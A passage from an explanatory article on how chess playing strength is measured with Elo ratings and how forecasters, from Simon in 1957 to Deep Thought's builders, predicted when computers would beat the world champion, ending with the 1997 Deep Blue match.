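# Forecasting when game-playing machines overtake people, and what happened to human players afterwards

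## How playing strength is measured and what it means to overtake people

Computer programs now play chess, Go and most other classic board games better than any human. From the 1960s on, people plotted the strength of game programs against time or computing power and extrapolated the trend to predict, with varying accuracy, when a machine would beat the best human player. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the strongest professionals in 2016. Since 2025, Andy Jones and others have used the same kind of curve to argue about the future of human work.

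Whether such a curve can show when a machine overtakes people depends on what the curve measures and which event counts as overtaking. Most of the curves show Elo ratings, which measure playing strength and are set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points each will score against the other.

### Elo ratings

The Elo rating system is named after Arpad Elo, an American physicist who developed it for the US Chess Federation around 1960. FIDE, the World Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, assumed that a player's performances over many games follow a bell curve around an average level. He made 200 rating points equal to one standard deviation of that curve. When two players meet, both performances vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points.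 A player with a 200-point lead should therefore outperform the opponent about 76% of the time.

The US federation later replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan recounts in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. The two have nearly the same S shape, and the logistic has a simpler formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so 76% over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. FIDE still uses a printed table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to it. The table in the current regulations, FIDE (2023), gives 92% for a 400-point lead. Above 735 points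 it rounds the favourite's score up to 100%, while the formula still gives the weaker player about one point in seventy games at that lead.

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Elo set the level of a strong club player at 2000 because chess players were already used to that number. On today's human scale, a beginner is somewhere near 800, a grandmaster needs 2500, and the record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. The range from beginner to best player is therefore about 2,000 points.

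### Why steady gains change results so quickly

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, which are a player's expected score divided by the opponent's. The odds equal 10^(d/400), where d is the player's rating lead, so every 400 points multiply them by ten and every 120 points roughly double them. If a player's Elo rating rises linearly while the opponent's stays fixed, the odds grow exponentially. The expected score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

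Suppose a program starts 400 points below a human whose strength never changes, and gains 50 points every year. Its odds against the human rise by a third each year and double about every two years and five months.

| Year | Program's rating minus the human's | Program's expected score | Change over the year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9.1% | – |
| 1 | −350 | 11.8% | 2.7 |
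| 2 | −300 | 15.1% | 3.3 |
| 3 | −250 | 19.2% | 4.1 |
| 4 | −200 | 24.0% | 4.9 |
| 5 | −150 | 29.7% | 5.6 |
| 6 | −100 | 36.0% | 6.3 |
| 7 | −50 | 42.9% | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.1 |
| 9 | +50 | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| 10 | +100 | 64.0% | 6.9 |
| 11 | +150 | 70.3% | 6.3 |
| 12 | +200 | 76.0% | 5.6 |
| 13 | +250 | 80.8% | 4.9 |
| 14 | +300 | 84.9% | 4.1 |
| 15 | +350 | 88.2% | 3.3 |
| 16 | +400 | 90.9% | 2.7 |

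Over sixteen years, the human goes from scoring ten points out of every eleven to scoring one, though the program's rate of improvement never increases. The score changes fastest in the middle of that period because the curve is steepest there. One extra rating point changes the expected score by an amount proportional to E × (1 − E), where E is the current expected score. This product is largest when E is one half. At a 400-point deficit it is a third of its maximum, and at an 800-point deficit about a twenty-fifth.

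In the eight years before the table begins, the program would have climbed at the same pace from 800 points behind to 400 behind, but its score would have risen only from 1% to 9%. Over the next eight years, its score rises by 41 percentage points. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no change and then a rapid fall in people's results, although the ratings would follow a straight line, with no discontinuity (a jump that puts performance years ahead of the earlier trend).

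Forecasters have good reason to use ratings instead of scores, but a program far below the champion is hard to rate from games against the champion. It loses nearly every game, and its losses give little information about how far below it is. Forecasters have to measure such a program against weaker people or other programs, and then trust that the chain of comparisons linking it to the champion is accurate.

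### Rating pools and calibration

After an event, a federation changes each player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score). K determines how much recent games count. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. With K at 10, a grandmaster who plays someone rated 200 points lower gains 2.4 points for a win, loses 2.6 for a draw and loses 7.6 for a defeat. If both players have the same K, one gains what the other loses, so the group's average rating stays the same.

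A rating pool is a group of players whose ratings come from games against one another. If no games link two pools, their ratings can't be compared. So if engines (programs that play board games) play only one another, their ratings can't be compared with people's. Their games can show that one engine is 150 points stronger than another, but adding the same number of points to every engine's rating would fit the results equally well.

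The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, has published ratings of chess programs since 1984. By 1995 its members had entered computers in serious tournaments for several hundred games against people, and they used the results to set the overall level of the ratings. Such games then became scarce because it was hard to find meaningful human opposition for strong programs. In a statement from August 2000, reprinted in Sonas (2003), *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, said that the level had until then rested on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. About a hundred newer games, from 1997 to 2000, suggested that the ratings were 100 points too high, so the association lowered them all by that amount. The Chessprogramming wiki records a series of such adjustments between 1985 and 2000, all downward and together worth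 about 280 points.

If the error were purely random, some corrections would have been upward. Sonas, a chess statistician, attributed the drift partly to search depth. If one program searches 17 moves deep and another only 15 or 16, the first finds everything the second does and a little more, which is a large advantage between two machines. The extra depth matters less against a human, who isn't calculating nearly that far ahead. Programmers could also buy older programs, find weaknesses in their prepared openings and exploit them. Sonas estimated that ratings on the Swedish list rose about 70 points a year, 40 from hardware and 30 from software, and thought it clear that programs were not improving that fast against people.

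In the forum post *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) went further and argued that lowering every rating by the same amount was the wrong correction. In Tomic's view, programs of the time shared the same strengths in short-range tactics and the same weaknesses in long-range strategy, so games among them magnified their differences. The list's ratings were therefore too spread out as well as shifted, with the best programs rated too high and the worst too low.

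Later attempts at conversion point the same way, though they are rough. In nimh's thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos used a rule of thumb by which one point on CCRL, a large engine list, is worth about 0.7 of a FIDE point, with the two scales meeting at 2800. He suspected the figure was 0.4 to 0.5 for the top engines. The Computer Chess Index (2026), another engine-only scale, ran bots on the chess server Lichess and found that one of its points corresponded to about 0.55 of a Lichess point, but cautioned that the two scales are not directly comparable. Kaufman noted in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that two engine lists agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines of strong amateur level, because they use different software to calculate ratings.

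How much this affects a forecast depends on the rating at which the two scales agree. Suppose the program in the table gains 50 points a year on the engine list, but those points are worth only 35 against people. If the scales agree at the program's starting level, the program needs more than eleven years to catch the human instead of eight. If they agree at the human champion's level, the list gives the right date, because the error shrinks to zero as the program reaches that level. The Swedish association's human opponents were mostly well below champion level, so forecasts based on its list were liable to give dates that were too early.

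Rating gaps can be stretched among engines too. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked how the engine Stockfish 17.1 could be rated near 3800 on one CCRL list and near 3600 on another. John Kominek answered in the same thread that the lists, one for very fast games and one for slower games, are unconnected pools, and that fast play widens the gaps between engines. He had also run an experiment in which, above a certain amount of calculation per move, each version of Stockfish played only against itself, with one side allowed more calculation. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. The newer versions could always draw a certain share of games against a stronger copy, which capped the rating gap. Kominek still had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both had the same allowance.

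The human rating scale isn't fixed either. FIDE published a proposal to compress ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, which would have given players near the bottom almost 400 extra points at once. The rules in force since March 2024 set a minimum rating of 1400.

### Hardware and thinking time

A program can run on different machines, so its rating applies to the program, the machine and the time limit together. Entries on the Swedish list specified the hardware, such as Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, which was rated 2440 in games at three minutes a move. The association found that doubling the processor's speed added about 70 points, both in the mid-1980s and in 1995. In a 2019 thread called *CCRL scaling versus human player*, one contributor would have bet on Carlsen against the engine Minic if it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, but on Minic if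 it ran on tournament hardware.

Changes in the best program's rating over time reflect both better software and faster machines, so a change of test equipment can look like an advance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress. The association had begun using new computers at the same time as it added Rybka 3, a much stronger program, and both contributed to the jump.

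Time limits affect people as well, so FIDE restricts which games count by how long players have. If either player is rated 2400 or above, each must have at least two hours for 60 moves, though for 2026 FIDE also accepts some events that give each player 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. A claim that a program has passed the best human is incomplete without the hardware and time limits used.

### What counts as overtaking people

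"Crossover" is the point at which machines become stronger than people at a game. Writers have used at least four tests for it, which can give dates decades apart even when applied to the same straight-line trend in machine strength.

The easiest test is to win one game against a grandmaster. In the table, the program scores 9% at year 0, eight years before it equals the human. If there are no draws, that gives it a 61% chance of winning at least one game out of ten. The date of a first win therefore depends heavily on how many games people agree to play. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, passed this test in 1988 by beating Bent Larsen.

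Beating the champion in a match is a harder test, but such matches are short enough for a weaker program to win. Again leaving out draws, a program rated 100 points below the champion would win a six-game match about one time in eight, and an equally strong program would win about one time in three. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) likewise notes that Deep Blue's 1997 victory doesn't show that it had the higher rating. It puts the crossover in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The group's page on historic trends instead dates superhuman chess to the 1997 match. The 2006 date also has a weakness, because it compares ratings from two different pools. Rybka's 51-point margin was smaller than the Swedish association's last correction, which was 100 points.

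A reliable majority against all humans is closer to what most people mean by "stronger". If the standard is scoring three points out of four against the best player, the program needs a lead of about 200 points, which it reaches around year 12. Checking this takes many games against varied opponents, because one rating may not describe a program's results against everyone. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, found that the top programs scored below expectation when they were rated more than 100 points above their human opponents, and above expectation against players rated over 2600. The program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina, which was worth a rating of about 2740 against the stronger field and about 2620 against the weaker one.

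People and machines never played enough games to settle well which was stronger. Regan counts a few hundred notable games between them under tournament conditions in forty years, with a dozen at most for any major version of a program. If two equal players play twelve games without draws, the 95% margin of error on their estimated rating difference is roughly 200 points either way, which is as large as the lead one would be trying to detect. This makes it less surprising that Sonas (2003), in *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?*, still denied that computers were bound to surpass people six years after Deep Blue's match.

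The strictest test is that no human has a realistic chance. If that means scoring one point in a hundred games, the machine's lead must be about 800 rating points, which the program in the example reaches in year 24, sixteen years after drawing level. Nobody is going to play a hundred serious games to check, so the evidence has to come from the engine pools. If the engine and human scales matched, Stockfish's rating of 3600 on the slower CCRL list would mean an expected score of just under 2% for Carlsen at his peak. Applying Laskos's factor of 0.7 lowers the engine's rating to 3360 and raises Carlsen's expected score to 6%. Laskos thought the formula still overestimated the human's score. For a 300-point gap it predicts 1.5 points in ten games, more than he expected Carlsen to score against the much older Stockfish 7, and he supposed that any points Carlsen did score would probably come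 from draws.

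## 1957 to 1985: the first forecasts and the link between search depth and rating

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. This is the best-known early forecast for chess, and it was not based on measurements. Simon had prepared the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes three more predictions for the same ten years: a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

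Simon and Newell based their forecasts on recent results and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The results in chess were slight. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* explains that they were working with Cliff Shaw on a program that examined only a few promising moves, as a person does, and so didn't depend on great computing power. A chess expert quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about this program and laughed at the forecast, because he "knew too much about chess". According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), programmers didn't get a machine to follow the rules of chess until 1958.

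Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts, links the optimism of the time partly to a belief that great chess rests on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour. Anyone who expected to find those principles soon had little reason to ask how fast computers would become. When Simon's ten years ended in 1967, the best-known program was MacHack-6, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. It played like an average tournament player, with a rating of around 1500, more than 1,000 points below the world's best. Deep Blue won its match almost forty years after Simon's talk.

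### Levy's bet

In August 1968 John McCarthy, a professor of artificial intelligence at Stanford, lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy told Levy that a program would be able to beat him within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives this as Levy's own account, but Regan names Newell as the man who took the bet. Levy recalled in *The History of Computer Chess* that he was earning £895 a year at the time.

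McCarthy's forecast was more modest than Simon's. Levy was rated 2380 in 1971, about 400 points below the peak rating of Bobby Fischer, who became world champion in 1972. Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when Chess 4.5, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, began to do well against people. He beat it that April. In *CHESS 4.5*, Frey thought that Levy's style had exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans.

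The program did better against people in fast games. In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, who had five minutes for all his moves. Programs therefore passed the easiest test of crossover, a single win over a grandmaster, eleven years earlier in fast chess than under tournament conditions.

Levy won his bet in Toronto in August 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, by 3.5–1.5 according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*. The program's 30% score corresponds to a rating about 150 points below Levy's, though five games are far too few to measure the gap well. Regan also estimated both players' strength from the quality of their moves, a measure he calls an intrinsic performance rating. He got 2120 for the program and 2280 for Levy, with margins of error above 400 points. Levy had correctly predicted that no program would beat him in a match within ten years,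 but programs had closed most of the gap in that time.

### Why faster computers play better chess

Part of that improvement came from hardware alone. In July 1976 Slate and Atkin entered Chess 4.5 in a California tournament, using the same version as the year before on a more powerful computer. The program was rated 1572, but it won all five games against people rated between 1693 and 1784. Frey wrote that the result surprised its programmers as much as anyone.

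A program of this kind generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, and continues to a chosen depth. Programmers count the depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. At the last ply, an evaluation function scores each position, mainly by counting the pieces and adjusting for factors such as control of the centre. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses the move that is best for it and worst for the other. This procedure, called minimax search, selects the move in the current position with the highest guaranteed score.

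Because the evaluation is crude, its accuracy depends heavily on where the search stops. Hsu and colleagues describe a program that searches exactly eight plies and appears to win a knight for a pawn, but the opponent can win the knight back on the ninth ply, which the program does not search. Most programs therefore follow sequences of captures to their end before evaluating a position. This reduces such errors, but a program can still miss quieter threats beyond its search depth.

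A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply multiplies the number of positions a search has to examine by about 38. A search to depth *d* has to examine about 38^*d* positions, which is more than four trillion at eight plies.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program examine far fewer positions and still get the same result. Suppose the program has fully examined one move and found that it guarantees a score of 3. It then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move limits the score to at most 2. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the other 37 replies and everything that follows from them.

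The saving is greatest when the program examines the best moves first. It then needs only one good reply to reject each worse move, so about half the plies add almost nothing to the work. The number of positions grows by a factor of about 38 every two plies, or roughly six (√38) per ply. At six per ply, an eight-ply search examines about 1.7 million positions. Chess 4.7 examined 3,600 positions a second, or about 650,000 in the three minutes that tournament rules allowed per move on average. By this arithmetic, it could search more than seven plies with pruning but fewer than four without it.

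### Belle's games against itself

In 1978 James Gillogly and Monty Newborn separately published what seem to be the first curves of playing strength against computing power, according to Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000). Newborn compared the number of positions that various programs examined in three minutes with their tournament results, and suggested that doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points. But the programs differed in more than speed, so better programming could explain some of the difference in their results.

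Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories avoided this problem by using self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess. In Thompson's first experiment, Belle played at fixed depths from three to eight plies. Each version played twenty games against the version that searched one ply deeper, for 100 games in all. On average, the deeper version was 246 rating points stronger, which is equivalent to scoring about 16 points out of 20. The gain did not shrink as the depth increased.

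Condon and Thompson then ran a larger experiment with depths from four to nine plies. Each version played every other version twenty times, for 300 games in total. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply. Regan describes the result as showing diminishing returns beyond depth 7, while Heinz sees slight hints of them from depth 6.

Neither experiment had enough games to show where the gains began to shrink. A score of 15–5 in a twenty-game match corresponds to a lead of about 190 points, but by the formula Heinz uses, the true lead could be from about 40 to 480. He concluded that at least 1,000 games per match were needed to detect diminishing returns. The average gain looks more reliable, because other researchers repeated the experiment with four more programs in the 1990s and got averages between 195 and 232 points per ply.

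Heinz ran the larger test with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. The program played seven matches of at least 1,050 games against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other, at depths from 5 to 12. As the depth increased, the deeper side won fewer games and drew more, and the decline was statistically significant. A forecast that assumes a fixed gain per ply would therefore overestimate strength at great enough depths.

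### From computer speed to a date

In the early 1980s that limit was still some way off, and programmers worked with a round figure of 200 points per ply. Combined with the cost of a ply, this gives a formula for the value of a faster computer:

rating gain = 200 × log₆(new speed / old speed)

A sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one ply deeper. Multiplying speed by six takes about 2.585 doublings, so at 200 rating points per ply, each doubling adds 200 / 2.585, or about 77 points. Newborn's figure of 100 points was somewhat higher. Without alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply deeper would take 5.25 doublings, and each would add only 38 points.

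The formula shows how hard it would have been for McCarthy to win the bet. In 1968 the best programs were perhaps 880 points below Levy. Closing that gap through speed alone would have required computers to become about 2,600 times faster in ten years, doubling in speed every ten or eleven months. Better software could have made up part of the difference, but Levy's confidence was reasonable.

Forecasting a date also requires a program's current rating on the human scale. By the early 1980s, programs had played enough tournament games against people to be rated this way.

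| Year | Program | Approximate level against people |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | 1500, an average tournament player |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000, the US "expert" level |
| 1983 | Belle | 2200, the US "master" level |

In 1983 Belle was 585 points below Fischer's best rating of 2785. At 200 points per ply, it needed to search about three plies deeper, which would require a machine roughly 190 times as fast. If computer speed doubled every two years, that machine would arrive in about 1998. If each ply added only 150 points, the date would be 2003. Thompson made a similar estimate in the early 1980s. He recalled in 2005 that, by his rough calculations, a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

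Levy and Newborn used a simpler method that ignored computer speed and plotted the best programs' highest tournament performances against the year. In the table, the top rating rises 700 points in 17 years, or about 41 points a year. At that rate, programs would have reached Fischer's record in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. The exact match is partly luck. The last four years in the table give 50 points a year and a date of about 1995, and Belle's rating came from the US federation, whose scale differs from FIDE's. Still, any of these calculations would have been far more accurate than Simon's forecast, and a critic could have challenged each number separately. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues used the same relation between speed and strength to project a rating of 3400 for the successor to their machine Deep Thought.

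### Whether the gains applied against people

All the forecasts based on the Belle experiments assumed that a rating point gained in self-play was worth a point against people. The doubts that Sonas and Tomic later raised about games between different programs apply even more to self-play. Two versions of Belle had the same evaluation function, so they misjudged the same positions in the same way, and neither could exploit the other's strategic mistakes. A human could prepare an attack over twenty moves, as Levy did with his long-range plans, and searching one ply deeper would often not reveal the danger.

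The length of the games may also have hidden diminishing returns from deeper search. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) accepted in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a program searching one ply deeper scored roughly 80% of the points, but argued that the benefit of each ply was falling. Programs made many mistakes and their games against themselves were unusually long, so even slightly better moves had many chances to decide the game. Returns visibly diminished in Othello and checkers. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the straight-line results in chess misleading for this reason. Heinz agreed that the question mattered but did not think their evidence would survive rigorous statistical testing.

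Results against people give a rough check of the rule. Chess 4.7 examined 3,600 positions a second, and programs of its family passed 2000 in 1979. Hitech, from Carnegie Mellon University, examined about 120,000 a second in 1986. A 33-fold increase adds just under two plies, or about 390 points, so the rule gives Hitech a rating of roughly 2390. Regan reports that in 1988 it became the first machine with a recognised rating above 2400. The two programs also evaluated positions differently, so speed does not account for the whole gain. Still, up to this level the rule did not greatly overstate progress against human players.

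## 1986 to 1997: rival projections of when a computer would beat the chess champion

Eight years after winning his bet, David Levy used the performance ratings of programs like Belle to forecast when a computer would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). A player's performance rating for an event is the rating at which the formula would have predicted the player's actual score. Levy's line through the ratings from 1967 to 1985 reached the champion's level in 1994, according to Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), an internet discussion among chess players and programmers.

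Many specialists would have thought that date far too early. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. Levy's method was also biased towards early dates if he used only each period's best results, as he and Newborn did elsewhere. A best result usually includes some luck, so a line through best results lies above the programs' normal strength. The programs were improving by about 41 points a year, so a line 100 points too high gives a date about two and a half years too early.

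### The Edmonton survey

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, Levy asked in what year a program would be able to defeat the human champion, and 43 computer scientists and strong players answered. He and Newborn published the results in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. Phelps and Whitley report a mean of 2005, which excludes anyone who answered "never", and a median of about 2000.

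Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1994. Larry Kaufman said 1995, and Robert Hyatt, the author of the program Cray Blitz, said 2000. David Cahlander said it would never happen. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his own trend line indicated. In December 1989 he played Deep Thought and lost all four games.

The question did not specify whether beating the champion in one game would be enough. When Jay Whitley put it to the internet group in 1993, Don Wedding answered 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match, and Roy Eassa answered 1993 and 2003. Paul Rubin also chose 1996 for a game but thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one after losing a game to a machine that kept improving. Hyatt, who had taken part in the survey, had understood the question to mean a match for the title.

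Hyatt had also changed his mind by then, and now expected the machine's victory between 2010 and 2020. For two years he had been unable to get his program to judge isolated passed pawns, which have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns in their way. Such a pawn wins some games, and in others the opponent surrounds and captures it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not, because the outcome lay too many moves ahead for any search to reach. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had created such a pawn, rated its position highly and then barely drawn the game. Hyatt thought deeper search would overwhelm most masters but not Kasparov.

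Some others in the discussion based their projections on computer speed. One contributor had suggested that a home computer with a 100 MHz Pentium chip might beat Kasparov. Richard Title replied that such a machine would be about four times as fast as existing ones, enough to search less than one ply deeper, and would raise a program's rating from 2400 to 2600 at best. In 1985, Steven Edwards had bet $50 that a program would reach 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won because of Hitech. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach champion level by the end of 1995.

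### The 3400 projection

The most ambitious forecast came from Deep Thought's builders, who began as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. By the summer of 1990, three of them had moved to IBM, and the machine had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters. The US Chess Federation rated it 2552. Its performance rating had been above 2600 since August 1988, when it reached 750,000 positions a second.

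In their *Scientific American* article of October 1990, Hsu and colleagues announced a successor that would examine about a billion positions a second. They gave its projected rating as 3400 without printing the calculation, but the rule of 200 points per ply reproduces it:

speed ratio = 1,000,000,000 / 750,000 ≈ 1,333

extra depth = log₆(1,333) ≈ 4.0 plies

rating gain = 4.0 × 200 ≈ 800 points

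projected rating = 2600 + 800 = 3400

Taking the speed ratio as a round 1,000 gives 3.9 extra plies of depth, a gain of about 770 points and a rating of about 3370. The team expected the machine to search 14 or 15 plies in most positions and 30 to 60 in forcing lines, where each side has few reasonable replies. They believed that speed alone would make it a serious challenger to the champion, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

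Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for its French edition, noticed that the numbers did not fit this cautious wording. His objection, which Alliot (1990) translated in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, was that a machine rated 3400 should score about 24 points out of 25 against Kasparov, who was rated 2800. The Elo formula gives 24.2. Nolot wrote that the team should therefore have predicted that the machine would destroy the champion. He did not believe it would, because he thought Deep Thought had no grasp of strategy and would still have none in 1992.

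Hsu answered in the same discussion that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious. The article did make the projection conditional on the relation between speed and strength continuing to hold, but the team gave no lower estimate to reflect their reservations.

The figure also involved two rating scales. Hsu and colleagues wrote that 3400 was 500 points above Kasparov's record, which implies a record of 2900, but his international rating was about 2800. They had probably converted his rating to the US federation's scale, which Deep Thought's rating used. If so, their projection was nearer 3300 on the international scale.

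### Kasparov's answer

In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In a 1989 interview translated in *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "ridiculous" and said a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare.

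Kasparov had good evidence for his confidence. In October 1989 he played two games in New York against an experimental version of Deep Thought that examined more than two million positions a second, and won both. "I'm very happy I could do in both games what I wanted," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer--Twice* (1989). Soon afterwards an IBM representative at Harvard announced the plan to examine a billion positions a second. Kasparov replied that once computers were strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way to deal with them, according to Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015).

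By 1990 Kasparov was conceding more, telling Deep Thought's builders that a machine of that speed might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion. Kasparov argued that the very best players could study a machine's weaknesses and prepare to exploit them. Donald Michie, who had bet against Levy in 1968, held a similar view, and in Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989) he pointed to the anti-computer style that Levy had pioneered.

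The 3400 projection was vulnerable to this argument because a rating reflects results against opponents in general, most of whom have not spent months preparing for one player. Hsu later accepted part of the criticism. His slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where strong players learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit them again.

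### Berliner's case for knowledge

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, led the Hitech project at Carnegie Mellon, separately from Hsu's group. In March 1989 Keene reported Berliner's prediction that computers would outplay the champion within four years. Berliner was as optimistic as Hsu about the date but disagreed with him about how programs would reach that level.

In a May 1990 exchange between Berliner and Hsu (1990), Berliner pointed out that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 without faster hardware. By the 200-point rule, gaining as much from speed alone would have required a machine about ten times as fast. The 1985 rating also weakens the rule's apparent success with Hitech, because the machine reached the rating its speed implied only after three years of software improvements.

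Berliner and three colleagues published a self-play experiment the same year. They used Hitech and Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, each at six depths from four to nine plies. Each of the twelve versions played sixteen games against every other, 1,056 games in all. Heinz gives the average gain per ply as 195 points for Hitech and 232 for Lotech.

These averages fit Hsu's side of the argument, since they match the Belle results and show the less knowledgeable program gaining more from depth. Berliner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that projections of this kind had repeatedly overestimated the real gains. In their abstract, which Regan quotes, they argued that small increases in depth could not close a sufficiently large gap in knowledge, and that deeper search with the existing level of knowledge would not produce a champion "in any foreseeable time". The experiment supported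 this only weakly. Rating gains appeared to shrink from depth six onwards, but, as with Belle, there were too few games to establish a decline.

Murray Campbell co-wrote both this paper and the *Scientific American* article. Their conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Hsu's team also planned to improve their machine's chess knowledge. The two conclusions differed over whether speed alone could produce a serious challenger.

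### From the plan to the machine

The machine planned for 1992 first played in 1996. Chabris, in *The Last Human Champion?*, blames the delay on a schedule too ambitious for a team of three. Hsu worked alone on the new chip for years, and according to his slides, the main design work began only in 1992. IBM nearly cancelled the project more than once.

In the meantime the team competed using Deep Thought 2, an intermediate machine that ran on up to 24 of the old chips and examined three to five million positions a second. It beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. In May 1995 it lost to a program on a personal computer at the world computer championship in Hong Kong. The first new chips arrived that September with a serious fault, and corrected ones followed in January 1996, a month before the match with Kasparov. The team had the complete computer for only about two weeks before the first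 game.

The 1996 version of Deep Blue had 216 chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Predictions for its six-game match against Kasparov ranged from a 4–2 win for the machine to a 6–0 win for Kasparov. Deep Blue won the first game, on 10 February 1996 in Philadelphia. No computer had beaten a reigning champion at the standard tournament time limit before. Wedding and Rubin had both named 1996, which was the right year if a single game counts.

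Kasparov then won the second game and drew the next two. In the fifth he offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov, but its team declined because they wanted to learn more about the machine, and Deep Blue lost. It also lost the sixth game badly, and Kasparov won the match 4–2. He had found the machine's weaknesses during the match and steered the games towards them, as he had said the best players could.

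### The 1997 match

For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chips, to 480. But Campbell and colleagues already considered the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on the evaluation function. The new chip could detect about 8,000 features of a position, up from 6,400, and many of the additions addressed faults that Kasparov or the team's grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had exposed.

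Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He had just won a very strong tournament, and his rating had reached a new high of 2820. He won the first game by following the usual advice for playing against computers, which was to play slowly and give up material for long-term advantages.

In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a quick gain of material to keep control of the position. Kasparov thought the decision so unlike a computer's that he later suggested people had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explained that Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, calculated that its first choice gave Kasparov good counterplay, and switched to a better move. Kasparov resigned that game in a position he could have drawn, as internet analysts soon discovered. The next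 three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5.

If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Over the two matches, he outscored the machine 6.5 to 5.5.

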